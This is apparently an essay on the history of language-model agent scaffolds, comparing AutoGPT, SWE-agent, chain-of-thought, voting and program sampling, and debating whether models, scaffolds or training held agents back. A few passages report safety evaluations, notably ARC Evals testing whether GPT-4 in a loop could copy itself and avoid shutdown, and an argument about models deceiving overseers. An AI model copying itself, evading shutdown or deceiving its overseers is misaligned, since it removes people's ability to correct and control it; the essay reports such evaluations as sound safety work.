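Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. (ARC-AGI-3, the set of games on which GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, is a later test.) The top score in the main ARC-AGI competition rose from 20% in 2020 to only 33% in 2024.

In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on the test's public leaderboard with GPT-4o, which had no special training for the puzzles. According to ARC Prize, he had the model make 2,048 attempts to write each puzzle's rule as a program. The example pairs include their answers, so a computer can run each program on them and discard any that get an example wrong.

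This method can work even if the model is nearly always wrong. If GPT-4o writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, 2,048 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including one. If it succeeds once in ten thousand, the chance is still 19%. Generating 2,048 programs costs much more than generating one, but nobody has to read the failures.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a single model can improve its results by making repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. That is an average gain of about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubles, so later points take far more attempts than early ones.

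In the 56% figure, a problem counts as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's tests. Those tests came from programmers who had already fixed the problem. Someone with a new bug would have to write tests first or choose among the attempts in some other way, and would probably do less well. ARC-AGI has less of this difficulty because every puzzle comes with examples to test against, although a program can fit them all and still get the new grid wrong.

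### Eleven calls, arranged three ways

The same model can look hopeless or nearly perfect depending on how a program arranges its calls to the model. Suppose a program makes eleven calls to a model that is right 60% of the time.

If the calls form a chain in which every step must succeed, the program works 0.6¹¹ of the time, or 0.4%.

If all eleven calls answer the same two-answer question and the majority decides, at least six must be right. With C(11, k) as the number of ways to choose which k calls are right, the chance is:

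C(11, 6) × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵ + C(11, 7) × 0.6⁷ × 0.4⁴ + … + 0.6¹¹ = 75%

If a perfect external check can pick out any correct answer, the program fails only when all eleven are wrong. It succeeds 1 − 0.4¹¹ of the time, which is over 99.9%.

| Chance that one call is right | Chain of eleven | Majority of eleven | Any of eleven, with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% | 25% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
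| 90% | 31% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Raising the success rate of each call from 60% to 99% takes the chain from almost certain failure to 90% success. It hardly changes the last column, because the program with a perfect check was already succeeding at 60%. This is probably the simplest reason that AutoGPT had to wait for better models and Greenblatt's method did not.

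All these figures assume that each call has the same chance of being right and that the calls are independent, so one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The figure for the chain also assumes that nothing repairs a failed step. If all eleven calls were instead right or wrong together, every arrangement would work 60% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore make voting and checking less useful, and make chains less likely to fail.

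Real models tend to repeat their mistakes. Wang and colleagues also tested LaMDA on a yes-or-no question: whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA was right 72.4% of the time. The majority of forty independent answers at that rate should be right more than 99% of the time, but voting raised LaMDA's score only to 73.5%, so it must have got many of the same questions wrong repeatedly. Brown and colleagues' result has the same explanation. If every attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

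The three arrangements aren't interchangeable either. A vote or a check gives one answer to one question, while a chain can do eleven different things. A vote can't build a whole website, but a program can check each part along the way. If a model is right 60% of the time and gets up to five attempts at each step, with a perfect check after each attempt, it would finish the eleven-step chain 89% of the time.

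### What the successes had in common

The table compares the five ideas with AutoGPT. A skill counts as shown in single calls if the model could already do the task, or its parts, when asked directly.

| Idea | Dependent steps | External check | Skill already shown in single calls | Fit between tools and model | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | A few, within one answer | None | Yes, 94% on one-step sums | No tools | GSM8K, 17.9% to 56.9% |
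| Voting | None between answers | None, but agreement stands in for one | Yes, 56.5% on the same problems | No tools | GSM8K, 56.5% to 74.4% |
| Reflexion | A few rounds of repair | Partial, since the model writes the tests | Yes, 80% on the same problems | Good, with ordinary code and error messages | HumanEval, 80.1% to 91.0%; MBPP in Python, 80.1% to 77.1% |
| SWE-agent | About 12 in a successful run | Partial, through a syntax checker and running code | Partly, on short programs | Very good, designed around GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench, 1.31% to 12.47% |
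| Sampling many programs | None between programs | Strong, through examples with known answers | Occasionally, which was enough | Good, with ordinary code | ARC-AGI, 43% with 2,048 programs |
| AutoGPT | 5 to 10 on GAIA Level 2, often 50 or more in ordinary use | Usually none | Rarely, 2.6% on GAIA Level 2 | Poor, with general commands and no worked examples | GAIA Level 1, 9.1% to 14.4%; Level 2, 2.6% to 0.4% |

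An idea seems to produce a large immediate gain only if the model can already do each part of the task. It also helps if few steps depend on earlier unchecked steps, and if there is a way to select good results without relying on the model's opinion, such as a test, a known answer or agreement among separate attempts. If the idea involves tools, their commands and output also have to suit the model.

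None of the five meets every condition fully, but strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. Chain-of-thought prompting had no check, so it needed a model that was right on most steps. Greenblatt's method had a strong check, so it could work even when GPT-4o was wrong hundreds of times per puzzle. AutoGPT, as most people used it, was weak on every condition. It ran long chains of steps with little to catch mistakes, on tasks GPT-4 could rarely do, using tools that didn't suit the model very well.

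### Small models and long loops

Chain-of-thought prompting looks like a problem for this account, because it did little or nothing for small models and made most of those with fewer than 10 billion parameters worse. Wei and colleagues describe the small models' reasoning as fluent but illogical.

But the small models also lacked the skill that the technique depends on. The researchers tested the same models on sums that take only one step, with no written reasoning:

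| Model | One-step sums, direct answer | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 8.0% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM 8B | 41.8% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2% | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9% | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1% | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The better a model is at single steps, the more it gains from writing several of them out. A model that gets each step right 41.8% of the time would get four in a row right only 3% of the time, which is worse than PaLM 8B's direct answers. At 94.1% per step, a model would get all four right 78% of the time. The real score was lower than 78%, presumably because steps in GSM8K problems are harder than one-step sums, but the calculation correctly predicts which model benefits.

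Reflexion has a similar limit. Starchat-beta, a weaker open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without it. Whether an idea is ready or premature therefore depends on the model it is used with. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, might well have looked like a failure with the models of 2020.

SWE-agent is evidence against any simple claim that loops had to wait for the models of 2025. It was a multi-step loop that used a GPT-4-class model, and it worked about a year after AutoGPT's release. Much of the improvement came from the loop itself. On SWE-bench Lite, moving from a single answer to a plain loop with a worked example added 8.3 points, slightly more than the special tools added.

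Its steps also depended less on one another than AutoGPT's did. In 51.7% of runs, the syntax checker rejected at least one edit. A rejected edit left the file unchanged, so the model could try again without cleaning up first. The model could also write a short script that reproduced the bug, change the code and run the script again, which it did very often. In April 2023, a user who asked AutoGPT to increase their net worth had no comparable test to give it.

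Even so, GPT-4 Turbo did not reliably recover from failed edits. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved problems they classified on SWE-bench Lite. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed ones averaged 21. They doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

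SWE-agent is better seen as a case in between. It immediately raised the score nearly tenfold, but it still failed on seven problems out of eight, and few programmers would hand their work to an assistant with that record. Most of the usefulness came later. With Claude Opus 5, the same team's much plainer loop solves 97% of SWE-bench Verified without the special tools.

SWE-agent also didn't use quite the same model as AutoGPT. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which had a much larger context window than standard GPT-4. Yang and colleagues considered a window the size of standard GPT-4's too small for their agent, so SWE-agent would probably have struggled in April 2023 even with its better tools.

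Reflexion's results outside programming also give the conditions some support. On the ALFWorld household chores, an agent using GPT-3 solved 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts when it could restart after a failure with notes on what had gone wrong. Each game could take 30 actions, but restarting turned one long chain into several attempts, and the game reported when a chore was complete. On the WebShop shopping tasks, the same method helped so little that the researchers stopped after four rounds. The model's notes on its failures there weren't helpful, and finding the right products would have required much more varied searches.

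An agent can easily restart a task in a simulated kitchen, but if it emails the wrong customers, it can't unsend the emails. The number of steps that can't be checked or undone is therefore probably a better measure than the total number of steps.

### A rule made after the results

These conditions come from ideas whose results were already known. With only six cases and four conditions, some pattern was very likely to appear. The choice of cases also favours the pattern, because all five successes involve maths or code, where checking is easiest. Many other such ideas from the same years met some of the conditions but failed to improve results, and people seldom write papers about those.

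After their experiments, Wei and colleagues suggested that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and larger models do little better than smaller ones without the technique. GPT-4 on GAIA's harder questions seems to meet all three conditions, but running it in a loop with AutoGPT lowered its score. They offered the rule only for chain-of-thought prompting, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that a rule drawn from one successful idea may not carry over to another.

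A fair test would first rate new ideas against the conditions, then measure the gains. Starace's study of scaffolds on GAIA registered its prediction in advance, but it tested a related rule, that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, and the results did not confirm it.

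## What does the case say about whether ideas or compute limit AI progress?

The agent loop was a simple idea that many people had at about the same time, so a lack of such ideas didn't hold agents back in 2023. A shortage of computing power doesn't fully explain the wait either. Models later became good at long tasks largely because of another idea, training them on whole tasks, which was nearly useless until companies had spent heavily on pretrained models.

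People who have worked on agents explain the delay in different ways. Some think capable models were scarce, while others think the models already had the ability but good scaffolds were scarce. Or models may have needed practice at acting, which no scaffold could give them. Each explanation fits only some of the evidence.

### Capable models were scarce

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1, calls scaffolds a "crutch" and says that "the ideal harness is no harness" in a June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He argues that scaffolds mostly make up for things a model can't yet do. Once a later model can do them, the scaffold is unnecessary and may get in the way.

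Brown's main example is reasoning. Before o1, developers built elaborate scaffolds that called GPT-4o many times to make it work through a problem. Reasoning models could do this when given only the question, and Brown says the old scaffolds often made them worse. He grants that scaffolds were useful in the meantime, but advises against working for six months on one that may be obsolete six months later.

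Karpathy, who in 2023 called AutoGPTs the next frontier of prompt engineering, had worked on an earlier attempt to build agents that failed. In the mid-2010s, OpenAI's Universe project tried to build agents that could use ordinary software. Karpathy wanted an agent that could do office work instead of playing games, so he worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that this was "way too early". The agent tried actions more or less at random and learned only when an attempt earned a reward, which almost never happened.

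To estimate roughly how bad the problem was, suppose the agent has 50 possible actions at every step and only one is right, so a random choice is right 2% of the time. The table shows how many attempts the agent would need, on average, for each success it could learn from.

| Chance that a step is right | Attempts per success, 10 steps | Attempts per success, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random choice) | About 10¹⁷ | About 10³⁴ |
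| 50% | 1,024 | About 1 million |
| 80% | 9 | 87 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 2.8 |

These figures are too pessimistic, because real tasks often have more than one right action and an agent can recover from some mistakes. Even so, no company could have bought enough computing power to train an agent in the first row. A pretrained language model can already predict fairly well what a person would click on to buy a book, so it starts several rows further down. Karpathy concludes that researchers had to build the language model first, and that the field tried to build complete agents too early several times.

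In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz agreed that the timing mattered. He added that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to arrive quickly and with little extra work. He also thought a focused effort could get well ahead of the usual level before it stalled, as the Atari game-playing research and Universe had.

The strongest evidence that agents had to wait for better models is mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop that came to solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified while its developers changed almost nothing but the model. SWE-agent is harder to explain this way, because it greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without any change to the model. And AutoGPT did worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same version of GPT-4, so a better program could have helped its users even before a better model existed.

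Scaffolds still matter, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, LangChain's Harrison Chase gives a reason to expect that to continue. He points out that a developer can't know what will be in the model's context at step 14, because any of the previous 13 steps might have added something. The scaffold has to choose what to keep, which BabyAGI did badly. Brown works for a company that sells models and Chase runs one that sells tools for building scaffolds, so neither is neutral.

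The larger weakness is that "better models" doesn't explain much unless we know what made them better. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and its time horizon was hardly longer. If AutoGPT had only needed the next model, GPT-4o should have helped much more than it did.

### The models had unused ability

People often get much better results from a model by using it differently, which supports the opposite explanation. If GPT-4 could already do far more in 2023 than its users saw, then a shortage of people who knew how to write good scaffolds held the agents back.

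Davidson and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure this unused ability. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase, but they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

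The researchers cite an estimate that the computing power for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. The findings are less encouraging for anyone with a clever idea and a small budget than they first seem, because many of the larger gains in the review came from techniques that train the model further. The biggest came from OpenAI's training of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Measured by how often people preferred the replies, this training was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute, although many other language tests showed little or no gain. Because this gain came from further training, we can learn very little about scaffolds from it.

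LATS is the only scaffold in the review with an estimate of how much extra training compute would give the same improvement. It explores several possible sequences of actions and uses test results and the model's own assessments to decide which to continue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so LATS helped GPT-3.5 at least as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute as a simple prompt each time it ran.

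Davidson and colleagues also describe AutoGPT and credit its loop with helping GPT-4 stay focused on its goal, but they don't estimate how much the loop helped. They measure an improvement by the extra training compute that would match it, which doesn't work for most agents because no amount of training lets a model open a web page on its own. They suggest comparing different agent designs instead, and note that few such comparisons existed. METR published its comparison of GPT-4 scaffolds three months later.

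The estimates are also hard to use for forecasting. Researchers tend to test a new technique where it does well, many of the techniques work only with large models, and it is unclear how the gains combine. Two techniques each worth a fivefold increase might be worth 25-fold together, or only fivefold if they fix the same mistakes. Eli and Joel, who tried to extend the analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that existing data were insufficient and experiments were needed.

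In 2025 people concerned with AI safety debated the same question under the name "AI overhang", a gap between what existing models could do and what anyone was getting out of them. Those who believed the overhang was large pointed to commercial programming agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and to how much a user could gain from an hour of learning to write better prompts. They worried that safety tests would miss dangerous abilities, because a tester would have to be as good at bringing them out as everyone who used the model over the next few years.

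Sceptics replied that Claude Opus 4 had solved 67% of SWE-bench problems with only a command line, compared with 74% in a fuller scaffold. They also thought METR's work on its scaffolds had achieved less than waiting six months for a company to train its models better. Another objection was that a detailed prompt for a particular task contains a lot of its author's knowledge. If the prompt lists the steps, the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit for completing the task.

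Unused ability explains why SWE-agent worked and why sampling thousands of programs took GPT-4o to 43% on ARC-AGI, but not why nobody found a loop that made GPT-4 reliable at long tasks. Thousands of developers had access to the model and a strong incentive to try. METR gained only 8 points from about another year of work on its scaffolds. GPT-4 also failed two-thirds of the Blocksworld puzzles even when the prompt contained everything it needed. The right scaffold for GPT-4 may have existed without anyone thinking of it, but that now seems unlikely.

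The argument may work better for newer models. *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, a 2026 essay, argues that today's models are so good that they are "severely underutilized", though it accepts that scaling remains essential. That could be true of today's models even if it wasn't true of GPT-4, because a more capable model can do more with a good scaffold.

### Models needed practice

One sceptic in the overhang debate made an exception for training. This person thought reasoning models had shown that better post-training could get much more out of a pretrained model, even if better prompts could not. On this view, AutoGPT needed a model trained differently, rather than a better loop or simply a bigger model. GPT-4 had learned from text about how people do things, but had little practice at choosing an action, finding out that it had failed and trying something else.

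Reinforcement learning provides that practice, but it needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, as the table of attempts above shows. Training agents on whole tasks therefore helps very little with a weak model and a great deal with a strong one. Because the idea and the compute multiply each other's effects, the improvement can't be divided into a share for each.

Brown, who thinks better models will replace scaffolds, also gives the best first-hand evidence that building better models required more than scale. When an interviewer suggested that reasoning had finally worked because of "smarter base models" and better data, Brown replied, "I don't think it's just that we have smarter base models."

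By his account in Latent Space, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in late 2021 that very capable AI was still far away because nobody had a general way to make language models think before they answered. In his own work on poker and other games, letting a program think first had helped as much as making it 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Sutskever agreed that something was missing but thought it might not be so hard to find, and he and others at OpenAI were already working on it.

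The work went slowly, and Brown did not consider the results conclusive until October or November 2023. OpenAI then had to decide how much computing power to take from other projects, which was controversial within the company. It released o1 in September 2024. So for about two years the main obstacle seems to have been the lack of a working method, and after that it was partly computing power and the willingness to commit it. Brown says a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it, and he likewise doubts that the method would have helped GPT-2.

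This is one participant's memory of his own company's success, but METR's experiment supports the general point, because post-training raised GPT-4's score far more than better scaffolds did. The timing also fits, since time horizons grew fastest after companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning.

Training doesn't explain everything, though. The models that made StackBlitz's product work came out a few months before o1, and much of SWE-agent's success came from its tools. AI companies also don't publish how much of each new model's improvement came from pretraining and how much from later training, so outsiders can't check.

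Reinforcement learning may teach models less than it seems to. Some researchers suspect that it mainly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, people who believed GPT-4 had unused ability were partly right, but they were wrong to think a program like AutoGPT could bring it out. Whether the ability was missing or only unreliable wouldn't have mattered to users in 2023, because they could change the loop but not the model.

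It is also unclear whether training on tasks with checkable answers helps with goals as vague as the ones people gave AutoGPT. Brown thinks it does, and cites OpenAI's Deep Research as proof, since nobody can automatically grade a long research report. But in METR's tests in late 2026, models still did worse on work that required judgement.

Dan McAteer's *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes models as absorbing the scaffold into their weights. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, moved from the prompt into training, and checking one's own work arguably did too. A scaffold can therefore be useful as a rough version of what training will later do properly. McAteer also reports that engineers noticed agents had "started to work" around Christmas 2025, but admits it is hard to say exactly why.

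The training explanation fits the evidence best overall. It explains why GPT-4o had a short time horizon despite its larger context window, why time horizons then grew rapidly, and why better scaffolds had only a modest effect on GPT-4's results. Any estimate of how much of the growth it explains is still a guess.

### The trouble with one case

People remember AutoGPT partly because similar loops later succeeded. Hardly anyone writes the history of an idea that fails and then fails again with a better model. A forecaster who studies only the remembered cases will conclude that premature ideas usually succeed eventually.

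Better models did not make every part of the 2023 designs of AutoGPT and BabyAGI useful. The cycle of choosing an action, running it and reading the result is still in use, but mini-SWE-agent has neither BabyAGI's separate call to reorder a task list nor AutoGPT's instruction to criticise every step.

AutoGPT's fame also made the wait look longer, because it was the best-known agent of its time but not the best. If we judge by SWE-agent instead, about a year passed between the first excitement and an agent loop that did something programmers could measure.

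The most serious problem is that people can excuse any failure by saying "it needs a better model" or "it needs a better scaffold". Neither claim means much unless the person making it names a date or a threshold in advance.

Karpathy's interview shows how hard this is in practice. He predicted that agents would take about a decade to work as well as an employee or an intern, and said the figure came from intuition. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "the models are not there". According to McAteer, agents started to work two months later. Both may be right, because McAteer was describing engineers' experience, whereas Karpathy already used programming agents every day and wanted agents that could also operate a computer well and remember what they were told. They had no agreed test for whether agents worked.

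A better prediction in April 2023 might have looked like this. To finish 80% of 50-step tasks without recovering from any mistakes, a model has to get each step right with probability

0.8^(1/50) ≈ 99.6%

A forecaster could have predicted that a plain loop would complete 80% of a specified set of 50-step tasks once a model got 99.6% of the individual steps right. If a model passed that threshold and the loop still fell short, the forecaster would need another explanation, such as mistakes that make later mistakes more likely. If the loop succeeded with a less accurate model, recovery from errors must have mattered more than expected.

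Mowshowitz's forecast was closer than most because he tied it to particular models. He expected agents built on GPT-5 to be far more robust, and GPT-5's time horizon turned out to be about 60 times GPT-4's. But he also guessed that important economic effects would begin within about a year, even without such a model, and that was too early.

### Would it have happened anyway?

If Richards and Nakajima had not released their programs, someone else would almost certainly have released a similar one within weeks. They published within days of each other, and the ReAct paper had already described the basic cycle. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals had put the model in a loop that ran code, to test whether it could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

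Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which ARC Evals grew, noticed the same thing about chain-of-thought prompting. Several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI researchers had discussed it before they trained the model. Christiano thought it failed to spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. He also thought AutoGPT and LangChain's tools had become popular before they really worked.

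The wave as a whole could still have mattered, even if no single program did. It attracted money, including the $12 million that Richards's company raised. It also had some effect on how researchers measured agents. The AutoGPT team helped create the GAIA benchmark, and the Voyager team compared its agent with AutoGPT.

AutoGPT also came up in policy discussions. Davidson and colleagues cited it as an example in arguing that developers should keep a "safety buffer" by applying protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, because cheap improvements after release may take it there. It isn't possible to say how much of this would have happened anyway, since ReAct and WebGPT had already given researchers good reasons to study agents.

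There is much less evidence that AutoGPT changed what the large laboratories did. Karpathy praised such programs in public shortly after returning to OpenAI, but he had wanted to build agents there since Universe. Brown doesn't mention AutoGPT in his account of how OpenAI's work on reasoning began. He traces it to research on games, conversations in 2021, and a worry that the company would run out of training data.

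He does give an example of real influence, OpenAI's announcement of o1. A researcher who had left OpenAI for a competitor before the announcement thought that colleagues were making too much of the reasoning work. When OpenAI announced the model, the researcher's new colleagues were alarmed, and the competitor changed its whole research agenda. The story is second-hand, but there seems to be no comparable account for AutoGPT, probably because o1 proved that a method worked, while AutoGPT mainly proved that many people wanted an agent.

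### Christiano's case for openness

In the summer of 2023, ARC Evals had to decide how much to publish about what language-model agents could and couldn't do. Some people who worried about dangerous AI thought this information would speed up its development. Christiano argued for publishing test results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in their design.

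Part of his argument was that an agent like AutoGPT works through steps a person can read and judge. If better scaffolds make such agents more useful, the world can reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive the people overseeing them.

Like Mowshowitz, he worried about an overhang. If companies spent billions on models and only millions on agents, a small investment later could produce a sudden jump. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later, so progress would be faster now and slower when the risks were greater.

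He put rough numbers on this trade. Let b be the number of days of delay gained later for each day of speeding up now, and v the value of a day later compared with a day now. The net benefit, in present days, is then:

bv − 1

Christiano guessed that b was about 0.5 and v was at least 2, which gives a result of zero or slightly better, so he was ambivalent about whether speeding up agents was good overall. He considered any value of b from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. With v at 2, that range runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

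He was more confident about the value of information. Governments and companies take precautions when they understand what AI systems can do, and he estimated that the benefits of sharing such knowledge were five to ten times greater than the harm from faster progress, though he called this a wild guess.

One objection in the replies was that practice with agents uses up easy improvements but also teaches people how to build agents, so they can make better use of the next model. Another was that laboratories might compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities. ARC Evals had partly avoided this by publishing how many of its agents completed each task, without saying which ones. On the other side, one commenter thought secrecy had hurt safety researchers, a few of whom had expected programs like AgentGPT while many others were taken by surprise.

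The sharpest disagreement was about where better agents would come from. A critic said that AutoGPT didn't work, and that breaking tasks into parts as it did hardly ever beat a good prompt. The critic expected companies to train models end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents harder to inspect. Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference.

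Voyager was a fair counterexample, but the critic was closer to right about training. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks became one of the main ways companies improve agents. This weakens Christiano's safety argument, although today's reasoning models still write out much of their work.

It also limits how far the overhang argument applies to AutoGPT. Open-source programmers could use up only the improvements available to them, and with GPT-4 those turned out to be fairly small. The larger improvements came from post-training, which required access to the models themselves and a great deal of computing power. More work on AutoGPT in 2023 could hardly have made the jump in time horizons between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more gradual.
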